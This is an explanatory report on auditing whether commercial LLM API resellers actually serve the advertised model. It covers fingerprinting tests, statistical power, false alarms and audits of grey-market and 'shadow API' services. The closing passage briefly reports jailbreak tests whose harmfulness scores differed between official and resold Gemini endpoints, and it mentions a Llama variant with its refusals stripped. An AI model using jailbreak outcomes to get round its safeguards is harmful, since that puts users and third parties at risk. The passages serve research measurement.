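To identify an unknown model, CAPTA calculates how likely each known model would be to give all the observed answers, then picks the one with the highest likelihood. It first adds one to every count so that a single unexpected answer can't rule a model out. In the example, the estimated probability of "giraffe" is 21/26 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3/26 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1/26 for each of the others. A reply of "giraffe" is therefore seven times as likely from Luna as from Sonnet.

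CAPTA used one answer to each of ten questions to identify the right model among 25, and succeeded in 99.0% of trials on average. It had the most trouble with Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which it confused about 5% of the time. The researchers used only seven of the models to design the questions, and accuracy on the other 18 was almost as high. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a similar result with free one-word answers, using 40 of them to identify the right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases. In both tests the true model was always on the list of candidates, so the results don't show how often the methods would detect a substitute from outside the list.

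### Stable answers at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, tests one claimed model directly, without a list of alternatives. Fang and colleagues used four models to measure how the difficulty of the questions affects the test. On well-known facts, other models gave the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time, so a matching answer was weak evidence of the model's identity. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On some questions between these extremes, the reference model repeated itself 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched it only 44% to 79% of the time.

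KBF has three stages:

1. **Collect the questions.** The tester asks the official model to propose obscure numerical facts in up to 15 fields, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The tester then puts each question to the model several times under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers. An optional check drops questions that a cheap model answers in the same way.
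2. **Measure the reference's own variation.** The tester asks the official model every question again, counts the answers that have changed, and calculates *p*₀, an upper limit on its true rate of disagreement with itself, at 99% confidence.
3. **Audit the endpoint.** The tester puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and counts the mismatches, *k*, among its *n* usable answers.

Each field has its own rule for what counts as a match. Boiling points can differ by up to 3 °C, for example, but chromosome counts must be identical. The p-value is the probability of at least *k* mismatches if the true rate were *p*₀:

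p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*₀ⁱ × (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. KBF reports the endpoint as different if the p-value is below 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave inconsistent answers to three of its 224 questions (1.3%), which puts the upper limit at about 4.4%. At that upper rate, chance would produce 15 or more mismatches 7% of the time and 16 or more 4% of the time, so KBF would flag an endpoint with at least 16. To be flagged, an honest endpoint would need about five times as many mismatches with the reference as the reference had with itself.

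The stored answers include mistakes that the genuine model makes reliably. These may be especially useful if a seller gives a cheap model a search tool, because a correct answer that the cheap model looks up will not match the genuine model's wrong one.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. KBF flagged all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a lower one, and none of the 16 genuine endpoints. In September 2026, they collected new questions for 28 models, including 13 recent releases, and again had no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 44 tests is a strong result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. The p-values also assume that mismatches are independent, but KBF sends its questions in groups of ten, so a fault in one request could spoil several answers at once.

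KBF missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the substitute was in a higher price tier. In ten of those 13, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. A stronger model can correctly answer many of the questions that a weaker one can, so it can give enough matching answers to pass. Few sellers would have a reason to substitute a more expensive model. KBF also passed all nine endpoints that served quantized copies of two models, which matters more to customers. Whether those passes are correct depends on whether the tester counts a quantized copy as the claimed model.

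The method is cheap. Collecting questions for six leading models cost $7.07, and the most expensive audit among the original 16 models cost $0.24. The September set included Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the software firm's model, Fable 5.2, with 453 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 2.6%. The firm could therefore expect KBF to work on Fable 5.2 after collecting new questions through Anthropic's API.

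### Counting tokens

Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. The count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and different models often use different tokenizers. Matching counts might therefore show that two models belong to the same family.

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this idea with 30 short and long texts, including English, Chinese, code and emoji. For each text, Chen subtracted one endpoint's token count from the other's. Hidden instructions of a fixed length would add the same number of tokens to every count, so the score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If the counts for three texts are 12, 20 and 31 at one endpoint and 17, 25 and 37 at the other, the differences are 5, 5 and 6, and the score is 2/3.

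Chen split 24 pairs of endpoints into two equal groups and used one to set a threshold. In that group, pairs from the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated pairs at most 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated them perfectly. Chen then applied the same threshold to the other 12 pairs.

Only six of those pairs gave usable results. Some endpoints limited the number of requests, others returned no token counts, and one wasn't available under the account's data settings. The test separated both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four related ones. It missed the pair of Qwen 3.8 models, which scored 0.54, and the pair of dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. Another pair of endpoints for V4 Flash and V4 Pro had scored 0.79 in the first group.

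With four related pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Even so, the failures show that models sold as one family don't always produce matching counts. Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence of a shared tokenizer and a shared way of packaging requests, but not of descent. A dishonest gateway could also report false counts.

### Parents and teachers

A developer can derive one model from another by further training the weights of an existing model (the parent) or by training a separate model on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Either way, the new model may inherit recognisable habits.

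In Bruckner's study, models' one-word answers gave some evidence of which family they belonged to. The model with the most similar answers was from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all the questions, was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at 0.27 to 0.31. Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from a Qwen model with public weights, as close as two halves of one model's answers typically are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

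Later training can hide a model's origins. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Meta's Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's data it was closer to Qwen models, at a distance of 0.303, than to any Llama model. A tester who relied on the closest match would have named the wrong parent. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training overwriting the inherited habits. Training on Qwen's outputs could also produce this pattern, but no one can tell from the distances alone whether that happened.

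Pasquini and colleagues saw a similar effect in five models that other developers had made from Llama 3.1 8B. LLMmap placed UltraMedical, which was further trained on medical data, furthest from the original. UltraMedical had begun to identify itself as an OpenAI model and phrased its refusals differently.

Tracing a model's parent is harder than recognising a known model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to search for the parents of 22 models. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for 5 and in the top three for 11. The signatures evidently carry some information about descent, but a tester who accepted the top match would usually have been wrong.

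Identifying a pupil's teacher raises further problems, because the pupil never contained the teacher's weights. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* found that some of a teacher's reasoning steps reappear in a pupil's answers, but a shared habit can have other causes. Both models may have learned from a third, or from web pages that contain a popular assistant's answers. The resemblance is also symmetrical, so it can't show which model learned from the other, although release dates may help.

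US agencies have alleged that Moonshot AI trained Kimi-K3 on Claude Fable 5's outputs. To test this through behaviour, a tester would need to show that Kimi-K3 resembles Fable 5 more than earlier Kimi models and unrelated models of the same age do. The most useful evidence would be shared arbitrary habits and unusual mistakes, since separately developed models could easily give the same correct answers. Even a clear result would support the allegation without showing how much of Fable 5's output Moonshot had used.

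### Why resemblance does not measure ability

A model trained on another model's outputs can copy its name, tone and characteristic answers without gaining its ability, as the imitation models of 2023 did. A model can also pass as a much weaker one, as some did with GPT-4.1-nano in Fang and colleagues' tests.

Models with similar signatures can also differ in important ways. Pasquini and colleagues examined five Llama variants, and the developer of the one with the signature closest to the original's had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It answered most other prompts much as the original did, so LLMmap placed the two close together. A customer who needed those refusals would have had to test for them directly.

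## Honest variation, partial substitution and recognised tests

An identity test can flag an endpoint that serves the model it claims to serve. This happens mainly because honest providers run the same model in different ways, and comparing them with a single reference can make a difference in settings look like a different model. A test can also miss providers that substitute another model only some of the time, because most of their answers are genuine. Allowing for more honest variation makes a small share of substituted answers harder to detect.

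### Legitimate configurations

Many providers choose their own sampling settings, system prompt and precision, often without documenting them, and also apply penalties to discourage repetition. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer. In the three-token example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a presence penalty of 1.5 would reduce A's score to 0.5 after its first use. A's probability would then fall from 67% to 31%, and B would become the most likely token. The same weights could therefore produce quite different text.

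*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, tests an endpoint against a list of legitimate configurations of the claimed model instead of a single reference distribution. Its composite null hypothesis is that the endpoint matches the model under at least one of these configurations. The tester has to write the list, which determines what the test can find.

### Unchanged models that failed the test

Miao and colleagues measured how settings affect distributional fingerprint auditing, their test based on five simple choices. They changed each model's configuration in up to 26 ways and compared its answers with a reference collected under the original settings. They audited each combination of model and configuration 100 times. Because the model itself stayed the same, every rejection was a false alarm about its identity.

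The researchers classed 11 of the changes as minor, such as adding "helpful assistant" instructions, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 or limiting the length of answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was least affected by these, but one still led to rejection in 31% of audits. Some minor changes caused frequent rejections of GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash. The comparison slightly favours Claude and GPT, because the researchers changed the temperature and top-p only for the other two models.

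Moderate changes, such as asking for direct answers, lowercase text or a structured data format, led audits to reject DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Large changes, such as adding a persona or a long irrelevant context, led them to reject GPT-6 Sol every time. Most large changes also led them to reject Claude and DeepSeek every time, but a few never did, so a tester can't predict the effect of a change from how drastic it looks.

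A reseller who silently overrides a customer's settings may well deserve a complaint, but for a different reason from one who substitutes a model.

In the IRIS study, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their own test, which asks for random strings. The next table shows how often the test flagged an endpoint after 80 requests.

| What differed from the reference | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
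| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature (1.5 or 2.0) | 30% |
| Temperature zero | 60% |
| Amount of reasoning | 61% |
| The model itself | 78% |

The test tolerates small changes in temperature, as intended. But it flagged a change in the amount of reasoning almost as often as a change of model, so a tester needs to match the reasoning settings before drawing any conclusion.

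### Counting the answers that don't fit

*API-TAIL* distinguishes a change of settings from partial substitution by looking at how unusual answers are spread across a batch. A change of settings affects every answer, while partial substitution adds a few that don't fit with the rest. The tester sends 200 different prompts, collects one answer to each, and runs the claimed model locally to measure how unlikely each answer is under that model.

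The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some variation is normal, and the test therefore compares each answer's total surprisal with the total that the model would expect from its own sampling:

z = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is its expected value, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer typical of the model has a z near 0.

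Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at every position in a ten-token answer. At a temperature of 1, a typical answer would have about seven As, two Bs and one C, which gives a z of −0.1. An answer with three As, three Bs and four Cs has a z of 3.3. At a temperature of 2, the same answer has a z of only 1.7, because the model would choose B and C more often.

The audit has three further steps:

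1. **Fit one temperature to the batch.** The software tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z-scores add up to roughly zero. If all the answers look slightly too surprising, a higher fitted temperature absorbs the difference.
2. **Count the answers that still stand out.** These are the answers with a z above 3 at the fitted temperature.
3. **Compare the count with a threshold.** Beforehand, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For every configuration, the tester finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

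The software has to fit a single temperature to the whole batch. If it fitted each answer separately, it could make the answers it was meant to detect look legitimate. Without any fitting, the threshold had to cover all legitimate temperatures, and the test detected nothing in three of the four main comparisons.

The researchers tested 26 ordinary endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. All 26 endpoints advertised 8-bit or 16-bit weights or gave no precision, documented no added system prompt, and applied the temperature setting. The researchers collected short answers of at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and long answers of up to 400 tokens at each provider's default settings. To measure statistical power, they replaced a tenth of the claimed model's answers with answers from a closely related model, using the previous release of the same size for Qwen and a mixture-of-experts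 model from the same family for Gemma.

| | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Power with 10% substitution | 33% | 69% | 89% | 100% |

The threshold of 7 explains the test's low power for short Qwen answers. In a batch of 200, about 20 answers came from the substitute, so roughly 8 of those had to look atypical for the test to flag the endpoint. Many short answers from the previous release were too similar to the new model's to look atypical. Increasing the batch to 400 requests raised the power from 33% to 62%.

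Across all the substitutes, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons. It failed almost completely in one, where the previous Qwen release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers. The power there never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The test easily detected the same release when another company served it. The platform's default settings may be responsible, since the test had a power of 42% on short answers from the same platform at a fixed temperature. A tester can't assume that a test which detects a substitute at one provider would detect it at another.

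The test's results depended heavily on the list of configurations. In an earlier study, the researchers had found that Qwen's developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. When they left penalties off the list, the test falsely flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. In 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. The list included a default system prompt, but evidently not one with the same effect.

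The researchers also applied the composite null hypothesis to adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test. Neither detected any 10% substitution of short answers with 200 requests. Both tests measure the overall difference between two sets of answers, and a penalty that affects every answer can easily change this difference more than a substitute that writes a tenth of them. The comparison puts both tests at a disadvantage because they were designed for simpler null hypotheses. But Model Equality Testing also had zero power in a separate check with settings closer to its original design, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

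An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The statistical power figures assume that the genuine answers come from the model's default configuration. A seller who both changes the settings and substitutes some answers might be harder to catch.

### Estimating the diverted share

IRIS can estimate how much traffic goes to a substitute, and it needs only text. The tester first collects random strings from the claimed model and from possible substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Any string that looks sufficiently unlike the claimed model's usual output counts as a "tell". The genuine model produces tells at a low rate *g* and the substitute at a higher rate *q*. If a share ρ of requests goes to the substitute, the overall rate of tells is:

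*f* = (1 − ρ) × *g* + ρ × *q*

Solving for ρ gives the estimate:

ρ = (*f* − *g*) / (*q* − *g*)

Suppose that 5% of the genuine model's strings and 65% of the substitute's are tells. If 23% of an endpoint's strings are tells, the substitute's estimated share is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. When the substitute is unknown, its rate of tells, *q*, is unknown too, but it can't be more than 100%. Setting *q* to 100% gives a minimum share of 0.18/0.95, or 19%.

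A single estimate can be inaccurate. In this example, with 80 requests, the endpoint's sample alone would give a standard error of about 8 percentage points. In three live trials, Zhang and colleagues diverted 30% of the requests to a known substitute and got estimates of 26%, 30% and 43%. Settings can also distort the result. An endpoint that served only the genuine model, but at temperature zero, had an estimated minimum share of 30%.

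Miao and colleagues estimate the share of requests diverted to a substitute by finding which substitute and share make the observed answers most likely. In simulations with half the requests diverted, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. The simulations used stored answers with fixed settings, so errors in practice could be larger.

The number of requests needed depends on how rare tells are in genuine answers. If they are so rare that a single one justifies a flag, the number needed to keep the chance of a miss below δ is:

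*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ρ × *q*)

With *q* at 65% and δ at 5%, the tester needs 47 requests to detect a diverted share of 10% and 93 to detect 5%, so halving the share roughly doubles the number of requests. The total false-alarm rate over 47 requests stays within 5% only if no more than about one genuine string in 1,000 is a tell. Confirming such a low rate takes nearly 3,000 reference strings, even if none of them is a tell. If tells are more common than this in genuine answers, the tester has to look for an excess of them, and halving the share then roughly quadruples the number of requests.

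IRIS makes this calculation from a pilot and fixes the number of requests before querying the suspect endpoint. It tended to underestimate the number needed. For a diverted share of 30% and a target power of 90%, its plans averaged 112 requests but achieved an average power of only 73%. They reached the target for just 18% of the model pairs for which the method could make a plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration samples of about 33 answers, so a tester should collect more reference data and treat the predicted number as a minimum.

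A larger experiment used 80 requests for every pair among 17 commercial and open models:

| Share of requests diverted | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs because their strings were too alike to audit in this way. Many of those pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and a seller might choose this kind of substitution. The false-alarm rate averaged 2% but reached 56% for one pair. A more cautious statistical test reduced that maximum to 39% and lowered the power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%.

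The formulas assume that the provider chooses the model separately for each request. A gateway might instead send whole sessions, or all requests during busy periods, to the substitute. In a simulation with 30% of requests diverted, the power fell from 100% to 77% when requests went to the same model in runs of about 16. The estimated share of diverted requests was still right on average, but the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 35% of the time. Spreading an audit over several days should help, because it samples more of these runs.

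### Quantized copies and mixed traffic

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested whether several kinds of evidence could reveal quantized models and mixed traffic. They trained four text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 examples from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate for different sizes of the same model. Quantization evidently has little detectable effect on the style of ordinary text.

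Model Equality Testing detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time on the smaller models, even when every answer came from that copy. It did better on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, so the researchers used those to test mixed traffic. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag the genuine model.

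Other checks had different weaknesses. The benchmark scores of 8-bit copies were already close to those of the originals, and a provider that mixed in genuine answers would narrow the gap further. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a high temperature could also explain a low score. Exact comparison was too strict, since no answer matched exactly when the researchers sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of two models.

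Token probabilities were the most sensitive software evidence, but they varied with the GPU and the serving program, and few APIs return them in full. Cai and colleagues conclude in a later version of their study that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

That verdict now seems too broad for mixed traffic, since *API-TAIL* detected most of the 10% substitutions it tried. Random strings have also revealed some quantized models that ordinary text did not. Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit copies of three small Qwen3 models. The share of 4-bit strings that were tells rose from 35% at 0.6 billion parameters to 100% at 4 billion. By the formula above, detecting a 10% share would take about 86 requests for the smallest model and 30 for the largest. But the researchers ran these 4-bit copies on their own machines, so the results are weak evidence about 8-bit copies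 at commercial providers. *API-TAIL* doesn't show whether those can be detected either, because its legitimate configurations include quantized weights.

### Recognised tests

A provider may treat requests differently if it recognises them as tests, so the results may not reflect the service that customers receive. Collecting more test answers doesn't solve this problem, because all the formulas above assume that the test requests are representative of normal use. *API-TAIL* has an advantage here because its prompts are ordinary conversations, mathematics and code. A customer with the model's weights could apply the same scoring to answers received during normal work.

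### What a flag is worth

If 100 of 1,000 sellers substitute models, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 honest sellers. Of the 125 flagged sellers, 80 (64%) would be substituting. The next table shows how this share changes with the quality of the test.

| Power | False-alarm rate | Dishonest sellers flagged | Honest sellers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
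|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 33% | 5% | 33 | 45 | 42% |
| 80% | 31% | 80 | 279 | 22% |

The third row uses *API-TAIL*'s power on short Qwen answers. The fourth uses the highest false-alarm rate found for a minor change to Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the assumption that every honest seller has made a similar change.

Repeating the test helps only if the false alarms are due to chance. If each honest seller has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each independent audit, both audits would flag only about 2 of the 900 honest sellers. Both would also flag 64 of the 100 dishonest sellers, so about 97% of the double flags would be correct. But the false alarms might come from 45 honest sellers with an unusual system prompt that the test flags every time. Both audits would then flag those 45 along with the 64 dishonest sellers, and only 59% of the double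 flags would be correct, which is slightly worse than the result of a single audit.

A better response to a first flag is to change the comparison. The tester can ask the seller which settings it uses and collect a new reference under those settings. For a model without public weights, the tester can collect several references through the official API under different plausible configurations, then apply Gao and colleagues' rule of flagging the seller only if its answers differ from all of them. A second test that uses a different kind of evidence, such as obscure facts, can also help, because the same settings are less likely to distort both results.

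The base rate also helps in interpreting a pass. In the original example, 20 of the 875 unflagged sellers are substituting, so a pass lowers the chance that a seller is dishonest from 10% to 2.3%. A customer with a lot at stake may still want better evidence.

### Shared seeds and reference weights

Much stronger tests are possible if the provider cooperates. In one, DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues re-run a provider's work with a shared seed. Many serving programs choose each token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the checker can reproduce those random numbers and see which token the claimed model should have chosen.

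Suppose tokens A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, and the seed gives random numbers of −0.2, 1.3 and 0.4. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 1.8, 2.3 and 0.4, so the correct token is B, which has the highest total. The gap is 0.5 if the provider returned A and 1.9 if it returned C. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, but a different model causes more gaps and larger ones. The checker limits the most extreme gaps, then averages them all over many tokens.

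This was enough to separate 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly the length of one long answer. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The method also has to allow for honest differences in hardware. With that allowance, a checker using the simple average could not detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one Qwen model, even after 10,000 tokens.

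DiFR has stricter requirements than the tests that use text alone:

- The checker needs the model's weights, so an outside customer can't use it on a closed model such as Fable 5.2.
- The provider has to accept seeds and share the code that samples tokens.
- The researchers have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one propose tokens.

At temperature zero, the checker doesn't need a seed, because the correct token is always the one with the highest score. But this check doesn't directly show how the provider handles requests at other temperatures. Configuration also affects the results. When Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on public Llama 3.1 8B services, two that diverged from the reference used an older conversation format and an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

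A provider can also send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. In the same study, these records revealed a 4-bit copy within about four tokens for all three models, and they don't require a shared seed. However, they show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated it.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can prove which software they are running, through a process called attestation. The hardware measures the program and model weights loaded into a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operator can't secretly alter. It then signs the measurement with a key from the chip maker. A customer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the published value for the claimed model. This check doesn't depend on the wording of the answers.

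Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 requests at a time, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, it fell by 15%, and the first token took 9% longer to arrive. The slowdown for a busy service therefore seems modest, although it could be different for larger models that run on many GPUs. Proving the same thing with cryptography alone is far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

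The main obstacle to attestation is that providers have to adopt it. They need suitable hardware and serving software that outsiders can inspect, and someone has to publish trustworthy measurements of the weights. The customer also has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Attestation would show whether an 8-bit copy is running, because its weights would give a different measurement, but not whether that copy is good enough for the customer's work.

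The reseller's hardware probably doesn't matter to the software firm, because a genuine reseller would forward requests to servers that run Fable 5.2. Those servers would have to produce the attestation and tie it to each answer, and the reseller would have to pass it on unchanged.

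## What audits of real services have found

Auditors of commercial AI services have mostly worked without the providers' cooperation, paying for requests like any other customer and studying the answers. Four audits published between 2024 and 2026 all found endpoints that did not behave like the advertised model. The auditors could not see what was running behind an endpoint, and some of their results fit an honest explanation as well as a dishonest one.

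### Llama endpoints in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on 31 endpoints at nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Groq and Perplexity. The endpoints offered Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They repeated each test on ten sets of answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flagged an endpoint only if at least half the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 of the 31, far more than chance would explain.

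All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint tested at Microsoft, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. One of the researchers had co-founded Together, but the team did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

Whether an endpoint passed depended partly on the prompts. Three of the 11 endpoints passed when they were asked to continue Wikipedia articles and failed only on programming problems or chat requests. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia alone, so they may have missed similar failures in those models.

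Some of the differences were as large as those between unrelated models. On the test's scale, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as Llama 3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's answers also varied less than those from Meta's weights. Its three published continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews all named the same publisher and year, while the three from Meta's weights differed. A service running the same model at a temperature lower than the requested 1 could produce this pattern, so the distance doesn't show that Perplexity was serving another model.

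Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar prompts, and Together quantized its models, though its endpoints passed.

The audit shows that about a third of these endpoints did not reproduce Meta's model at normal precision and the requested settings. It doesn't show why. Zhu and colleagues found that even a missing space at the start of each answer can make an endpoint fail this test. The results are also too old to be strong evidence about the same companies today.

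### The market for resold access

The companies in that audit ran public models on their own hardware. Customers have more reason to suspect resellers of closed models such as Claude, because of their low prices. Okta, which sells login and identity software, reported in 2026 that grey-market sellers offered 70% to 90% off subscription prices. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, describes "transfer stations" that sell Chinese developers access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Many of these customers can't buy access directly.

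A seller can offer such discounts without substituting another model. The operators of Poison Claude, one of the services that Okta investigated, say they collect cloud accounts that come with free credit, such as $100 from Amazon, and charge customers 5% to 15% of the official price for access. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users. According to Okta, the service passed their prompts on to Anthropic and returned the answers. Another seller, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits that AI companies give to start-ups.

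Other methods are worse for the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that sellers also use stolen credentials, substitute other models for the one advertised, and resell customers' prompts and answers as training data. Reselling this data may give some sellers a reason to serve the genuine model, since answers from a cheaper one would presumably be worth less. But a seller has a motive to switch to a cheaper model if their free credit runs out or the developer closes their accounts.

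### Shadow APIs in research papers

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to proprietary models without documenting where the requests go. Some of this access is sold in places where the models' developers don't offer it. The researchers first searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 called at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for the same web addresses, the researchers eventually identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

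Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three of the more popular services, which they call A, E and H. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap identified the wrong model at 11 of them (45.83%). At three others it identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. LLMmap correctly identified all eight models through their official APIs.

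The 11 mismatches are not all of the kind a dishonest seller would choose:

| LLMmap's closest match | Endpoints | Claimed model and match |
|---|---|---|
| A small public model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B (twice), GPT-4o-mini as Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-Chat as Gemma 2 9B |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same developer | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner as DeepSeek-Chat (twice), DeepSeek-Chat as an earlier release |
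| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini-2.0-flash as Gemini-2.5-flash (twice), GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini as GPT-5 |

At least one case in the last row makes little commercial sense. Service H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI charged $10.00 for GPT-5. A seller paying OpenAI's price would have lost money on every answer, so it is more likely that LLMmap failed to distinguish two closely related models or that the seller had free credit.

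The two matches between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B are also doubtful. Those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, and a model with 9 billion parameters is unlikely to score that high. The actual model may have been a strong one missing from LLMmap's library, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

### Checking the tests themselves

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on the six endpoints they had built to measure error rates. They had mislabelled the models behind three of these, following patterns from the audit, with GLM-4-9B labelled as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

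| | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 96% | 88.33% |
| Honest endpoints flagged | 3% | 4.67% |
| Substitutions missed | 5% | 18.67% |

At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one mismatch on average, so random variation can't explain 11 mismatches. However, all three substitutes were already in LLMmap's library, so the check provides little evidence about unknown substitutes or honest sellers with unusual settings.

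On the real services, the two tests mostly agreed about the endpoints that LLMmap had matched to the wrong model, but often disagreed about those it had matched to the right one. With answers to AIME problems, Model Equality Testing rejected 10 of the 11 mismatched endpoints and 1 of the 13 others. With answers to the GPQA science questions, it again rejected 10 of the 11, but also 6 of the 13. This is good evidence that most of the 11 endpoints differed from the official ones in some way. It doesn't confirm that LLMmap identified the substitutes correctly, because Model Equality Testing doesn't identify which model an endpoint is running.

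### Correct names and wrong answers

Services often failed to match the official model's accuracy even when a test identified the model as genuine. Gemini-2.5-flash's score on MedQA fell from 83.82% to about 37% at all three services, although LLMmap recognised the model. Its score on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. On MedQA, each service had the same result as Google's API, right or wrong, on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. A shared supplier or a common way of handling requests could explain why the services' figures are so similar.

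Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro passed both identity tests on AIME but scored 40 points lower on it than the official model. Its answers also varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of 1,162 tokens compared with 3,054 for the official model. A limit that cut off long reasoning would explain both differences.

The researchers then used a regression to see what predicted a loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints. A mismatched identity was associated with an extra loss of 0.22 points, but the standard error was 7.25, so the true effect could be up to about 15 points in either direction. When they left out the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, the estimate rose to 7.72 points and was borderline statistically significant. A mismatched identity may well reduce accuracy on average, but 24 endpoints are too few to show it reliably.

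A high price did not guarantee the advertised model either. Service A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, but its answers looked like those of a different model.

The differences could mislead safety researchers as well as ordinary customers. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. With one jailbreak, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through each of the three services. A study using any of the three would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

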